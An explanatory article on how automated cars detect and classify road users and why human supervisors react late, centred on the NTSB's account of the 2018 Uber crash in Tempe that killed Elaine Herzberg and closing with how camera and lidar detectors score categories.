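# Why self-driving cars misclassify road users, and why human supervisors take over too late

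## How an automated car reads the road and where humans fit in

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while it is active, including steering, accelerating, braking and watching the road. Robotaxis run on such systems with nobody in the driver's seat. Many more cars have a weaker driver-assistance system, which steers and brakes but leaves the driver to watch the road. In both cases, the software must work out from sensor readings that a shape at the kerb is a person rather than a signpost, and predict roughly where that person will be three seconds later. Both also rely on a human, either in the driver's seat or in an office that may be on another continent, to help when the software gets stuck or makes a mistake.

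### One pedestrian, from sensor to brakes

Companies publish little about how their systems work, but crash investigators sometimes publish more. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes each stage of the software in an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Uber has since changed the software, which was a development version, but its stages are still a good guide to how an automated car reads the road.

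Suppose a man steps off the kerb in the middle of a block, 60 metres ahead of a car travelling at 45 mph, or about 20 metres per second. Laser light, radio waves and ordinary light reflect off him to the car's sensors, which record distances, echo strengths and pixels. The perception system is the part of the software that turns these readings into a list of objects. Its first step is detection, which identifies a cluster of readings as an object at a particular place. Classification then assigns the object to a category, usually using a neural network trained on labelled examples. Uber's software had categories for vehicles, pedestrians and bicyclists, plus "other" for anything unknown. Tracking links successive detections of the same object into a record called a track, and the system uses the past positions in that track to calculate the man's speed and direction.

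The software next predicts where each object will go. Uber's software generated several possible paths for an object from its tracking history and a goal typical of its category. For example, it generally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. If the software misclassifies a moving object, it may therefore predict the wrong path too. When a predicted path crosses the car's own, the motion planner changes the car's speed or steering, gently if there is time and with hard braking if there isn't.

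Often there isn't. Uber's system would brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared. At that rate, a car travelling at 45 mph needs about 29 metres to stop. In the example, that leaves 31 metres, or about a second and a half, for everything that happens before the brakes are fully on.

Each stage works on the output of the one before. The planner receives only a list entry for the man, and if that entry is wrong or missing, it will produce a sensible plan for the wrong situation. Some newer designs blur the stages. S&P Global Mobility (2026), a market-research firm, notes that Tesla moved early to "end-to-end" driving with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software. In this design, a trained network turns sensor data into driving commands without separate hand-built modules in between. The network still has to get the man's position and likely path right in some form, but it may not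 produce a list where an investigator could later look up how he was labeled.

### What each sensor measures

Lidar measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses. A pulse that hits a person 60 metres away returns in 0.4 millionths of a second, and half that time multiplied by the speed of light gives the distance. Many such measurements form a three-dimensional outline of the surroundings. Lidar works at night as well as by day because it supplies its own light, but it is of little use for anything that depends on colour, such as a traffic signal. The measured points also spread apart with distance, so a distant pedestrian may show up as only a handful of dots, and fog or heavy rain scatters the light.

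Radar does the same with radio waves, and it also measures an object's speed towards or away from the car directly, from the change in the echo's frequency. Darkness doesn't affect it, and bad weather affects it less than it affects lidar. CleanTechnica's *6th Generation Waymo Driver Launches into Life* (2026) reports a claim by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, that its newest radar performs better in rain and snow than the previous one. Radar gives only a coarse picture of an object's shape. A human body returns a weak echo compared with a car, and a stationary object is hard to separate from echoes off the roadside. A wider beam also has a shorter range. The radars on Uber's test car reached 180 metres in a beam 20 degrees wide, or 65 metres in one 90 degrees wide.

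A camera records what the other sensors miss, such as colour, lettering, the state of a traffic light, or which way a person is facing. But it doesn't measure distance, so software has to infer that from apparent size and context, or from the difference between two cameras' views. Cameras also need light, and low sun or oncoming headlamps can wash out the picture.

Automated cars therefore usually combine lidar, radar and cameras, which Waymo (2021) and others call sensor fusion. Uber's test car had one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras; the sixth-generation set that Waymo (2024) announced has four lidars, six radars and thirteen cameras. The industry has long argued over whether a car needs all three kinds of sensor. Waymo (2026) says that more than 200 million miles of driving have settled the question and that cameras alone are not enough, though the company is assessing its own design.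 Sensors can also disagree, so the software needs a way to resolve conflicts between them. Uber's software ranked some sensors' tracks above others and gave more weight to recent observations.

### Who must notice that something is wrong?

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts automated cars on a scale from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5. The scale is closer to a division of labour than a ranking of how capable the car is, though people tend to read it as a ranking. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* defines the levels by the roles that the user, the driving automation system and the rest of the vehicle play. The level applies to whichever feature is running, so one car can change level from one road to the next. For understanding late takeovers, the column that matters in an early summary table, SAE International's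 *Automated Driving*, is the one that lists who monitors the driving environment.

At Level 2, the system steers and controls the speed, but the driver has to watch both the road and the system for as long as the feature is on, according to guidance from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the American carmakers' association.

At Level 3, the system is responsible for noticing what is on the road. Under the same guidance, the human does not have to monitor the road or supervise the feature, but must stay available because the system may issue a takeover request, a signal to resume driving. As a small exception, the SAE role table reprinted in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation* also requires the "fallback-ready user" to be receptive to failures in the vehicle's own systems, such as a broken suspension, which anyone in the seat would feel. Under this scheme, a Level 3 user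 therefore fails in their role by sleeping through a takeover request, but not by overlooking a pedestrian.

A Level 4 system must both notice problems and handle them, within the area and conditions it was designed for. If it can't continue, it brings the car to a "minimal risk condition", typically a stop at the roadside, and no human needs to take the wheel. Level 3 is a rather odd arrangement because the user is allowed to look away but must still take over in some situations. If a Level 3 car could always stop itself safely whether or not the user responded, it would be a Level 4 car.

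### The four human roles

The most common human role is supervising a Level 2 car from the driver's seat. By July 2026, 70.5 percent of new passenger vehicles in China had Level 2 functions, according to an official quoted in Xinhua's *Chinese smart cars accelerate from test track to commercial competition* (2026). In Europe, BMW sells a system that, according to S&P Global Mobility, allows hands-off motorway driving at up to 130 km/h, with lane changes that the driver confirms by eye gaze. BMW also used to offer Level 3 on motorways at up to 60 km/h, but electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) reported that the company planned to drop it because it was expensive and worked in few situations. The Level 2 system is faster and much cheaper, but it makes the driver responsible again for noticing hazards while removing the steering that used to keep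 the driver occupied.

China, by contrast, is moving ahead with Level 3 cars, which rely on the driver as a fallback. A pilot fleet of Arcfox Alpha S sedans, from the Beijing carmaker BAIC, had covered more than 150,000 km on public roads by 16 October 2026, Xinhua reports. People's Daily's *China makes significant progress toward commercial application of autonomous driving* says the system may be used only on designated roads, in a single lane, and at no more than 80 km/h in Beijing. Accounts differ slightly on how much attention the driver must pay. An official in China Daily's *L3 autonomous driving takes to city streets* (2026) says the driver need not monitor the road continuously and only has to respond to requests. People's Daily says the driver may look away briefly, but will get a takeover request after closing their eyes for long or unfastening the seat belt. Changan, the other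 carmaker with an approved model, expects to mass-produce Level 3 cars in 2027, according to Gasgoo's *Zhao Fei* (2026).

A test operator is an employee in the driver's seat of a development vehicle. Waymo has used them on Californian freeways this autumn. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that on 11 November 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered active construction zones, and that Waymo said it would continue testing there with specialists behind the wheel. The car in such a test may be meant for Level 4, but the operator does a stricter version of a Level 2 driver's job. Uber's procedures, for example, required operators to keep their hands hovering above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake.

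Remote assistants work away from the car. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey and based on an inquiry to seven American companies in early 2026, describes workers who step in when a car cannot proceed or its software is uncertain how to. They generally give guidance without steering or braking. Waymo's cars often send requests as multiple-choice questions, according to a company statement in The Autopian's *A lot of the reactions to Waymo AVs using human intervention*. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported in March that Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis. That is about one person for every 43 cars, so the assistants can't be watching each car continuously.

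### Warned hand-offs and silent failures

In a hand-off, the system passes control, or a decision, to a human. Uber's test car sounded an alert for two kinds of hand-off, but gave the operator much more notice for one than for the other. When the car was about to leave its mapped area, it sounded an alert in advance, and if the operator didn't respond, it sounded another and began to slow down. When a sensor failed or the software hit a fault, the alert came only at the moment the system disengaged.

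In a silent failure, the car gives no warning and keeps driving as if nothing were wrong. The human has to discover the error unaided, by comparing what the car is doing with what the road requires. That takes up part of the same second and a half available for everything else.

Uber designed its software to hold back braking for one second after detecting an emergency, and not to alert the operator when that second began. During the delay, the software checked the hazard again or the operator could take over. The company said it was worried about false alarms, which would have made the car swerve or brake violently for hazards that didn't exist.

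More often, though, the system doesn't alert the supervisor because it can't detect the error. It can send an alert only when something it can check is out of bounds, such as when the car reaches the edge of the map, a sensor stops sending data, every path ahead looks blocked, or the best available label has a low score. A wrong label with a high score meets none of these conditions, because the software has only its list of objects to rely on and nothing in that list indicates a mistake.

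Even a system with accurate confidence scores can mislabel a road user without calling for help. Suppose it calls for help whenever its best label scores below 95 percent, and labels scoring 99 percent are right 99 times out of 100. It won't call for help with the one that is wrong. Designers could raise the threshold to catch that error, but then the system would also call for help with the 99 labels that were right.

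Perception errors tend to be silent, but some leave traces that software could monitor, such as a label that keeps changing or conflicting lidar and camera readings. All seven companies refused to tell Senator Markey's office how often their remote assistants step in, so outsiders can't work out what share of errors comes with a call for help.

Waymo's trouble with construction zones looks like an example of this. The company recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June 2026 because the software had failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones. A passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that during a ride in May his car sped up even though there were signs, lights and police in the distance. One would not expect a car to do that if its software had registered any doubt. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that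 the company issued another recall in November because its cars might enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. Neither news report mentions whether any of the cars had called a remote assistant, so this reading is plausible but unproven.

If this is right, only the supervising driver and the test operator can catch such an error, and only if they are watching the road. A remote assistant would not be called, and a Level 3 user is allowed to look at something else.

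## The Tempe crash of 2018, second by second

At 9:58 p.m. on Sunday, 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own automated driving system. The test operator, 44-year-old Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. She had been on public roads for about 39 minutes and was on her second lap of an 11.2-mile test route. The system had been driving continuously for the last 19 of those minutes.

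The road was dry that night, and streetlights lit the stretch where Herzberg crossed. In the dashboard camera video, she emerges from near-blackness only about two seconds before the impact, but NTSB investigators who stood at the site at the same hour could see much further than the video suggests. Four nights after the crash, Tempe police had an officer in dark clothes stand near the median with a bicycle while another officer drove the same car slowly towards the spot. The driver could make out the figure from 194 metres away, though the driver was looking for it.

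Herzberg was crossing 116 metres south of the nearest crosswalk. Signs on the median directed pedestrians to that crosswalk, but a decorative brick strip across the median looked like a path. Her bicycle had no side reflectors. Her blood contained methamphetamine at a level that the NTSB said strongly indicates impairment.

### The last six seconds

The table sets the car's own data beside the video of the operator, both as the NTSB reports them.

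| Seconds before impact | Machine | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg about 107 metres ahead. Label: "vehicle". No predicted path. Speed: 44 mph. | Looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, as she has been since about 6 seconds before impact |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects her as a new object. Label: "other". Prediction: stays still. | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Label: "vehicle". Prediction: stays still. | Looking down |
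| 3.9 | Label remains "vehicle". Prediction: travels along the lane to the car's left. | Looking down as the car leaves a bend, 74 metres from the point of impact |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Label switches several times between "vehicle" and "other". Prediction switches between staying still and travelling along the left lane. | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Label: "bicycle". Prediction: stays still. | Looking down |
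| 2.5 | Label remains "bicycle". Prediction: travels along the left lane. | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Label: "other". Prediction: stays still, partly in the car's lane. The system plans to steer around her. | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Label: "bicycle". Prediction: in the car's path. Steering around her is no longer possible, so the system registers an emergency and holds back braking for one second. | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
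| 0.2 | The hold ends. An alert sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown. Speed: about 41 mph. | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | The system disengages. | Starts to steer left |
| 0 | Impact at 39 mph. | Brakes 0.7 seconds afterwards |

The car lost about 5 mph in the last second and a half, but there is no good evidence that it slowed for Herzberg. It had begun to slow for a right turn at the next junction. Because of a small communication delay, the NTSB could not tell whether the slowdown planned at 0.2 seconds had started before Vasquez took the wheel.

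The failure came after detection. The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash, and the system tracked her until impact. But it never classified her as a pedestrian, and it took 4.4 seconds to treat her as a hazard.

### Three design choices that hid her path

Uber's software based its path predictions on tracking history and typical goals, and three features of that design combined badly.

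Whenever the software changed an object's label, it stopped using the object's previous tracking history to predict its path. That left a single position, which isn't enough to calculate speed or direction. Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time, but the software restarted its prediction with each new label.

The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other". It treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were already directly in the car's way. So whenever the label went back to "other", the software planned as if the woman walking towards the car's lane were standing still in another lane.

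The software also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that such a person would cross, but only from their measured movement, and only if it kept detecting them and classifying them as a pedestrian.

The predictions were little better when the label held steady. At 3.9 seconds the software had kept the label "vehicle" for 0.3 seconds, which gave it a short tracking history and the usual goal for a vehicle, so it predicted that Herzberg would travel up the left lane, parallel to the car. It did the same with "bicycle" at 2.5 seconds. Both predictions were off by about 90 degrees. If either label had lasted, the tracking history would have recorded more of her sideways movement and might have corrected the prediction, so a constant wrong label could conceivably have done less harm than the switching.

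By the time the software predicted a collision, it was barely predicting anything. She was already in the car's lane.

It is unclear how much the missing crossing goal mattered that night. In one passage, the NTSB seems to blame it for both the missing "pedestrian" label and the wrong path. But according to the same report, the software assigned goals after labels, so the missing goal can't have caused the wrong label. It did remove a safeguard that would have helped if the "pedestrian" label had appeared even briefly. The report does not clearly establish why that label never appeared.

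The missing goal is harder to excuse as an oversight about something rare. Uber's training course had operators rehearse encounters with jaywalkers using motorised dummies, but the company had not prepared its software for people crossing in the middle of a block. Operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while testing, and the fleet had driven this particular route about 50,000 times.

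Avoiding Herzberg 1.2 seconds before impact would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed the system to use. That was still true after the one-second hold. In that situation, the system was designed to give an alert and slow the car gradually, rather than brake hard to reduce the speed of the impact.

### Where the operator was looking

Uber had fitted a camera that faced the driver's seat, so the record of where Vasquez was looking is unusually good. The car was moving for 31.5 of its 39 minutes on public roads, and for 34 percent of that time, or nearly eleven minutes, she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and happened on the first lap, on the same section of North Mill Avenue where the crash took place 23.5 minutes later.

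In the last three minutes or so before the crash, the safety driver looked down 23 times. Seven of those glances lasted at least 3 seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9. The final one began about 6 seconds before the impact, just before the radar first detected Herzberg, and lasted about 5 seconds. The Tempe police put the moment she looked up at half a second before the crash (Sperling, 2018, *Arizona Uber Driver Was Streaming ‘The Voice’ on Hulu*), slightly later than the NTSB did.

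According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. The estimate is a range because the car was coming out of a bend, where drivers mostly watch their own lane, so even a careful driver might have missed her at first. The bend ended 3.9 seconds before impact. From 44 mph, the car needed 2.1 seconds of maximum braking to stop, so a driver had about 1.9 seconds from the end of the bend, or 3.5 seconds from the first radar detection, to start braking.

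These figures look conservative. They amount to subtracting the 2.1 seconds of braking from the time to impact, as if the car would have kept its full speed while it braked. A car braking steadily to a stop covers only half that distance, in this case about 21 metres, which takes 1.1 seconds at full speed. If the brakes had reached full force at once, they could in theory have gone on as late as 1.1 seconds before the impact and still stopped the car short of the pedestrian. The operator still looked up too late to stop the car, because she had about one second left in which to recognise what she was seeing, decide what to do and move.

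The investigation ruled out the operator's inexperience, fatigue and impairment as factors, although the evidence on impairment is thin. A police drug specialist examined her at the scene and saw no grounds for a test, and Uber never asked for one, although its own policy required a test after a crash. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, had no reprimands on her record, and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

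### The safeguards that Uber removed or rarely used

When Vasquez began training, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, and the other sat in the passenger seat and noted anything unusual on a laptop. In September and October 2017 the company merged the two jobs. It had installed a tablet that made note-taking simpler, and using one operator per car allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB objected that the remaining operator now had to look away from the road at times to use the tablet, and that she no longer had a colleague who might spot a hazard or remind her what she was there to do.

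The camera that recorded her gaze could have served the same purpose, but supervisors rarely reviewed its footage. Uber said they usually did so after a report of a possible violation, but couldn't document how often. Investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at video of Vasquez. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the checks caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones; Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. Because the checks were so infrequent, the true number was probably a good deal higher, and managers had reason to suspect this before March 2018.

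Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations, who had no background in safety management, was responsible for safety on top of other duties.

The Volvo XC90 also came with a forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but Uber disabled both whenever its own system was driving. It did so because Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and because the brake controller could not prioritize conflicting commands.

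Volvo later simulated what its system would have done in 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle, assuming the driver did not respond. The system would have sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. In 17 variations the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

Volvo was testing its own product, and its model assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed. The real car was also travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the top speed at which the system was meant to handle pedestrians, when the brakes would have come on. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, provided some independent support by recreating the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or hit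 it at a much lower speed. The exact score of 17 out of 20 deserves little weight, but the factory system would probably have at least reduced the force of the collision.

The warning may matter as much as the braking. It would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, about 1.5 seconds before Vasquez looked up and 2.3 seconds before the only alert she got.

### Probable cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because she was "visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal ..."

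It listed three failings by Uber as contributing to the crash:

- "inadequate safety risk assessment procedures"
- "ineffective oversight of vehicle operators"
- a "lack of adequate mechanisms for addressing operators' automation complacency"

The board attributed all three to the company's inadequate safety culture. It also cited two further factors, the impaired pedestrian's crossing of the avenue outside a crosswalk and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing. Arizona let companies test without applying for permission as long as a person sat in the car, so no state official had reviewed Uber's plan for keeping that person attentive.

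"Automation complacency" here means that the person supervising an automated system fails to monitor it adequately. Researchers have found it in aviation, shipping and industrial control as well as in cars.

### The criminal case and the operator's account

Prosecutors charged only one person, Vasquez. Fortune (2019) reported that Sheila Polk, the Yavapai County Attorney handling the case for neighbouring Maricopa County, had found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and wanted the police to investigate Vasquez further. In September 2020 a grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty before trial, on 28 July 2023, to the lesser offence of endangerment, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers had asked for six months of unsupervised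 probation. The conviction was for an "undesignated" felony, which a court could reclassify as a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

Her description of those seconds changed over time. She told the police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere". She told the NTSB that her personal phone was in her purse, that her work phone was on the passenger seat, and that she had been using the tablet just before the crash. But the tablet's data show that she had not touched it for about 19 minutes. Claims Journal (2018) reported that police had also obtained Hulu records showing that her account had streamed the talent show *The Voice* for 42 minutes that night.

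Her lawyers later gave a different account in an 83-page motion filed in 2021, which Phoenix New Times' *Was the Backup Driver in an Uber Autonomous Car Crash Wrongfully Charged?* describes. They said the phone near the console was her work phone, in a black case, and that video shows her taking it out of her purse. They said her personal phone, in a gold case, lay on the passenger seat, playing the show while she listened through an earpiece. At the sentencing in 2023, the lawyers said she had been looking at a messaging program that Uber's employees used, NHPR reports.

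The two versions put different phones on the passenger seat, which hurts her credibility, but the later one is possible. Hulu's records prove that the show was playing, not that she was watching it, and the bottom of the console was outside the camera's view. Which screen she was looking at matters somewhat for Uber because, according to the motion, the company allowed operators to exchange work messages while on the road. The NTSB lists a ban on phone use among Uber's policies, so either the defence is wrong about this or the ban had a large exception.

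The motion also claimed that Uber had told its operators that the Volvo's automatic braking was always on. It further claimed that an Uber manager had spent 48 minutes on the phone with a Tempe detective soon after the crash, describing the company's disregard for safety and offering documents that the detective never requested. The Tempe police stood by their investigation. Both claims would matter if true, but no jury weighed them because Vasquez pleaded guilty.

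Safety advocates quoted in Streetsblog's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) thought the charge against the supervisor was too narrow because it left out her employer, the carmaker and whoever designed the road. Marc Green, a human factors analyst, argues on his website, Visual Expert, that the police reconstruction ignored the evidence that people supervising a self-driving car perform worse than people driving an ordinary one. He accepts that the NTSB took that evidence seriously. In *Death By Uber 4*, he says the board correctly described an inevitable loss of vigilance after dozens of routine laps, but then "inexplicably" named the supervisor as the probable cause.

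Green is more convincing about the ranking of causes than about the operator's conduct. Lost vigilance would explain why an operator facing the road failed to notice a pedestrian, but it doesn't explain as well why she started a television show. The show began at 9:16 p.m., a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so boredom on that night's drive can't have been the reason. After 73 laps without coming to harm, she may well have concluded that watching was safe. But she had completed three weeks of training and knew that the rules banned phones, and most people would expect someone in that seat to look at the road more than she did.

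By the NTSB's own evidence, either an attentive operator or the Volvo's factory braking would probably have prevented the crash, and a second person in the car might have too. When each of several missing safeguards would have been enough, ranking one as the cause and the others as contributing factors is a judgement about responsibility rather than physics. That is awkward for an agency that, under its own rules, does not assign fault or blame. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, came close to making this point in a statement attached to the NTSB report. He agreed with the findings but called the crash "predictable and avoidable". He described both the operator and Uber's managers as complacent, the managers because they had dropped the second person when testing seemed to be going well.

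Punishing Vasquez may have been fair, but it did not change the conditions for the next operator, who would have faced the same long, uneventful shifts with the same software and no one checking the video. The board addressed all six of its recommendations to organisations: two to the federal road-safety regulator, two to Arizona, one to the association of state motor-vehicle administrators and one to Uber.

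### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and a week later Arizona's governor suspended the company's right to test in the state. Uber resumed testing on 20 December 2018 in Pittsburgh, on a one-mile loop with a top speed of 25 mph.

By then Uber had reversed most of the choices described above. The software now kept an object's past positions when its label changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross in the middle of a block. Uber dropped the one-second hold on braking and let the system brake hard even when that would only make a collision less severe. It moved its own radars to a different frequency so that Volvo's warning and braking systems could stay on. Each car again carried two people, and the one behind the wheel could spend no more than four hours per shift in that seat. A new camera system sounded a chime when that person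 looked away from the road for several seconds, and reported it to a supervisor.

The hold on braking was meant to guard against false alarms, so removing it might have led to more of them. Uber told the NTSB that it had seen no increase, but that was at 25 mph, where a car has far more time to check what is in front of it. The change might still have increased false alarms at 45 mph.

Uber also reran the crash in simulation, using software from September 2018 and Herzberg's recorded positions. This software labelled her a pedestrian from 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact. It predicted that she would cross, started braking more than 4 seconds before that time, and did not hit her.

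Uber ran this test itself, on the scenario its engineers had most reason to fix. They had the data from this crash for six months before that version of the software existed, so a failure would have been alarming. The result does suggest that the car's sensors were adequate for the task, since the simulated software did not need to detect Herzberg any earlier than the real car did. It is much weaker evidence of how the system would have handled road users it had not already encountered, such as a person in a wheelchair or one pushing a shopping trolley. Uber sold the self-driving division to Aurora Innovation in December 2020, according to Phoenix New Times.

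## How a detector assigns a category

The NTSB report lists the labels that Uber's software gave Herzberg, but not the calculation that produced them. Published detectors are easier to examine, so this section describes one from 2015 for camera images and one from 2018 for lidar. Newer systems have replaced many of their parts, but most still end by scoring each category on a list.

### From pixels to a label

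*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) describes a camera detector that *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) still calls a leading choice for high accuracy. The detector takes a colour image, resized so that the shorter side is 600 pixels. A convolutional neural network, which slides small learned filters across the image, reduces it to a grid of about 60 by 40 positions. Each position holds a few hundred numbers, called features, that summarise the surrounding patch of the image. Training adjusts the filters until the features are useful for reproducing the boxes and categories that human annotators gave to example images, without anyone deciding what the features stand for.

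The detector tries nine candidate boxes, called anchors, at each grid position, one for each combination of three sizes and three shapes. This gives about 20,000 candidates per image. A small network estimates how likely each box is to contain an object of any kind, and shifts and resizes the box to fit better.

Many of the candidates cover the same object, so the detector removes duplicates. It measures the overlap between two boxes as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. If the overlap exceeds 0.7, it keeps only the box with the higher score. About 2,000 boxes remain, and the detector passes the best 300 to another network, which scores each one against a list of categories, including "background". After removing duplicates again, the detector discards every box whose best score is below a confidence threshold. The output is a short list of boxes, each with a category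 and a score.

All this took about 0.2 seconds per image on a graphics card of the time, using the larger of the two networks that Ren and colleagues tried. A car at 45 mph travels 4 metres in 0.2 seconds.

### From laser points to a label

A lidar scan consists of points rather than pixels. *PointPillars* (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018), from the self-driving developer nuTonomy, divides the ground into squares 16 centimetres across and groups the points above each square into a vertical column, or pillar. Typically about 97 percent of the pillars are empty. Each point enters the network as nine numbers: its three coordinates, the strength of its reflection, and its offsets from the middle of the pillar and from the average position of the pillar's points.

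A small network converts each point into 64 features and keeps the highest value of each feature in the pillar. Placing these values at the pillar's position on the ground produces an overhead image, with 64 values per square instead of a photograph's three colour values. A convolutional network can then process it much like a camera image. The detector scores the categories in a single pass, without separately checking whether a box contains anything, and then removes boxes that overlap by more than 0.5.

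The default candidate box for a pedestrian is 0.6 metres wide, 0.8 metres long and 1.73 metres tall. The default box for a cyclist has the same width and height but is 1.76 metres long. A person walking beside a bicycle has a footprint about as long as the bicycle, so the cyclist box is likely to fit better.

Lang and colleagues report that their detector commonly mistook pedestrians and cyclists for each other. In one example, it labelled a pedestrian and a table together as a cyclist. It also easily confused pedestrians with poles and tree trunks.

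Duplicate removal can still leave one road user listed as two, a pedestrian and a cyclist. A default pedestrian box centred inside a default cyclist box overlaps it by only 0.45, just under the limit for removal, so both can remain if the final boxes stay close to those sizes.

### A near tie between labels

The last layer of a detector gives each category a raw score, which can be any number. Many detectors then apply the softmax function, which turns the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

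$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the raw score for category $i$ and $p_i$ is its share. Suppose a detector with only three categories processes an image of a woman pushing a bicycle, and its raw scores are 0.47 for "bicycle", 0.34 for "pedestrian" and 0 for "other". The exponentials are 1.60, 1.40 and 1.00, which add up to 4.00. The shares are therefore 0.40 for bicycle, 0.35 for pedestrian and 0.25 for other, so the label is "bicycle".

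A moment later, the front wheel passes into shadow and a streetlight lights the woman's legs. If the raw score for "bicycle" falls by 0.1 and the raw score for "pedestrian" rises by 0.1, the final scores become 0.36 for bicycle, 0.39 for pedestrian and 0.25 for other. The label is now "pedestrian", although neither final score has moved by more than about 0.04. If the software passes on only the winning label, the later stages can't take into account how close the scores were.

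The confidence threshold can cause a worse error than choosing the wrong label. With a threshold of 0.5, none of the three categories qualifies in either image, so the detector discards the box, even though it gave "bicycle" and "pedestrian" a combined 75 percent and a car should avoid hitting either one.

Some detectors instead score each category independently, so the scores need not add up to 1. A higher score for "bicycle" then doesn't force a lower one for "pedestrian", but the software still needs a rule for when both scores are middling.

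### Trading misses for false alarms

Two measures describe how well a detector performs at a given threshold. Precision is the share of its reports that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it reports. Take an invented test with 100 pedestrians:

| Threshold | Found | Missed | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 60 | 40 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 10 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
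| 0.3 | 92 | 8 | 45 | 0.67 | 0.92 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 lets the detector find 12 more pedestrians but adds 35 false alarms, about three for each extra pedestrian. Whether this makes the car safer depends on how it responds to a false alarm, because needless hard braking is also dangerous.

Average precision summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds in one number. Researchers plot precision against recall as the threshold varies and measure the area under the curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector. But a car on the road runs at one threshold, and two detectors with the same average precision can perform quite differently at that threshold.

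A test also needs a rule for what counts as finding an object. In *nuScenes*, Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) published a widely used set of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. They count a detection as correct if its centre lies within a set distance of the real object's centre. They did not use overlap because a small error in position can reduce it to zero for something as narrow as a pedestrian. They calculate average precision at distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres, then average the results over those distances and ten categories.

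According to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026), a detection must match the object's category as well as its position. A pedestrian detected in the right place but labelled "bicycle" therefore counts as two errors, a missed pedestrian and a falsely reported bicycle. But under the loosest distance limit, a pedestrian reported almost 4 metres from their true position, roughly the width of a traffic lane, counts as found.

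In *Enabling Pedestrian Safety using Computer Vision Techniques*, Kohli and Chadha (2018) independently tested four publicly available detectors on the Tempe dashboard video and found that they differed in how soon they detected Herzberg. Her full outline is visible by frame 73, and the crash comes at frame 95. YOLO and RetinaNet found her at frame 74, just under 0.9 seconds before impact. SSD found her only at frame 90, with about 0.2 seconds left. The fourth, an older method based on hand-designed features, found her at frame 75 but produced false alarms throughout the video.

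Kohli and Chadha also tried brightening the video and increasing its contrast. None of their techniques led to earlier detection, and most made YOLO less reliable, often causing it to miss her in some frames. The public video is dark and low quality, so the test is weak evidence of what Uber's own sensors could have detected. The gap of two-thirds of a second between YOLO and SSD is more informative, because both processed the same video.

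### Where wrong scores come from

A detector can choose only from the categories on its list. nuScenes annotators labeled 23 kinds of object, but the standard detection task uses only ten, leaving out others such as animals, debris and objects that people push or pull. A detector trained for this task has to treat a dog as background or assign it to the wrong category. Uber's list had an "other" category for such cases, with the drawbacks seen in Tempe.

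Rare objects also give the network few examples to learn from. In nuScenes, the most common kind of object has about 10,000 times as many annotations as the rarest. In nuImages, a related set of camera images, only 8,075 of the labelled cycles, or 22.4 percent, have a rider, according to the catalogue Dataset Ninja. Most of the other 28,000 or so are presumably parked. A network trained on these images gets many more examples of empty bicycles than of ridden ones, and probably very few of bicycles that someone is pushing.

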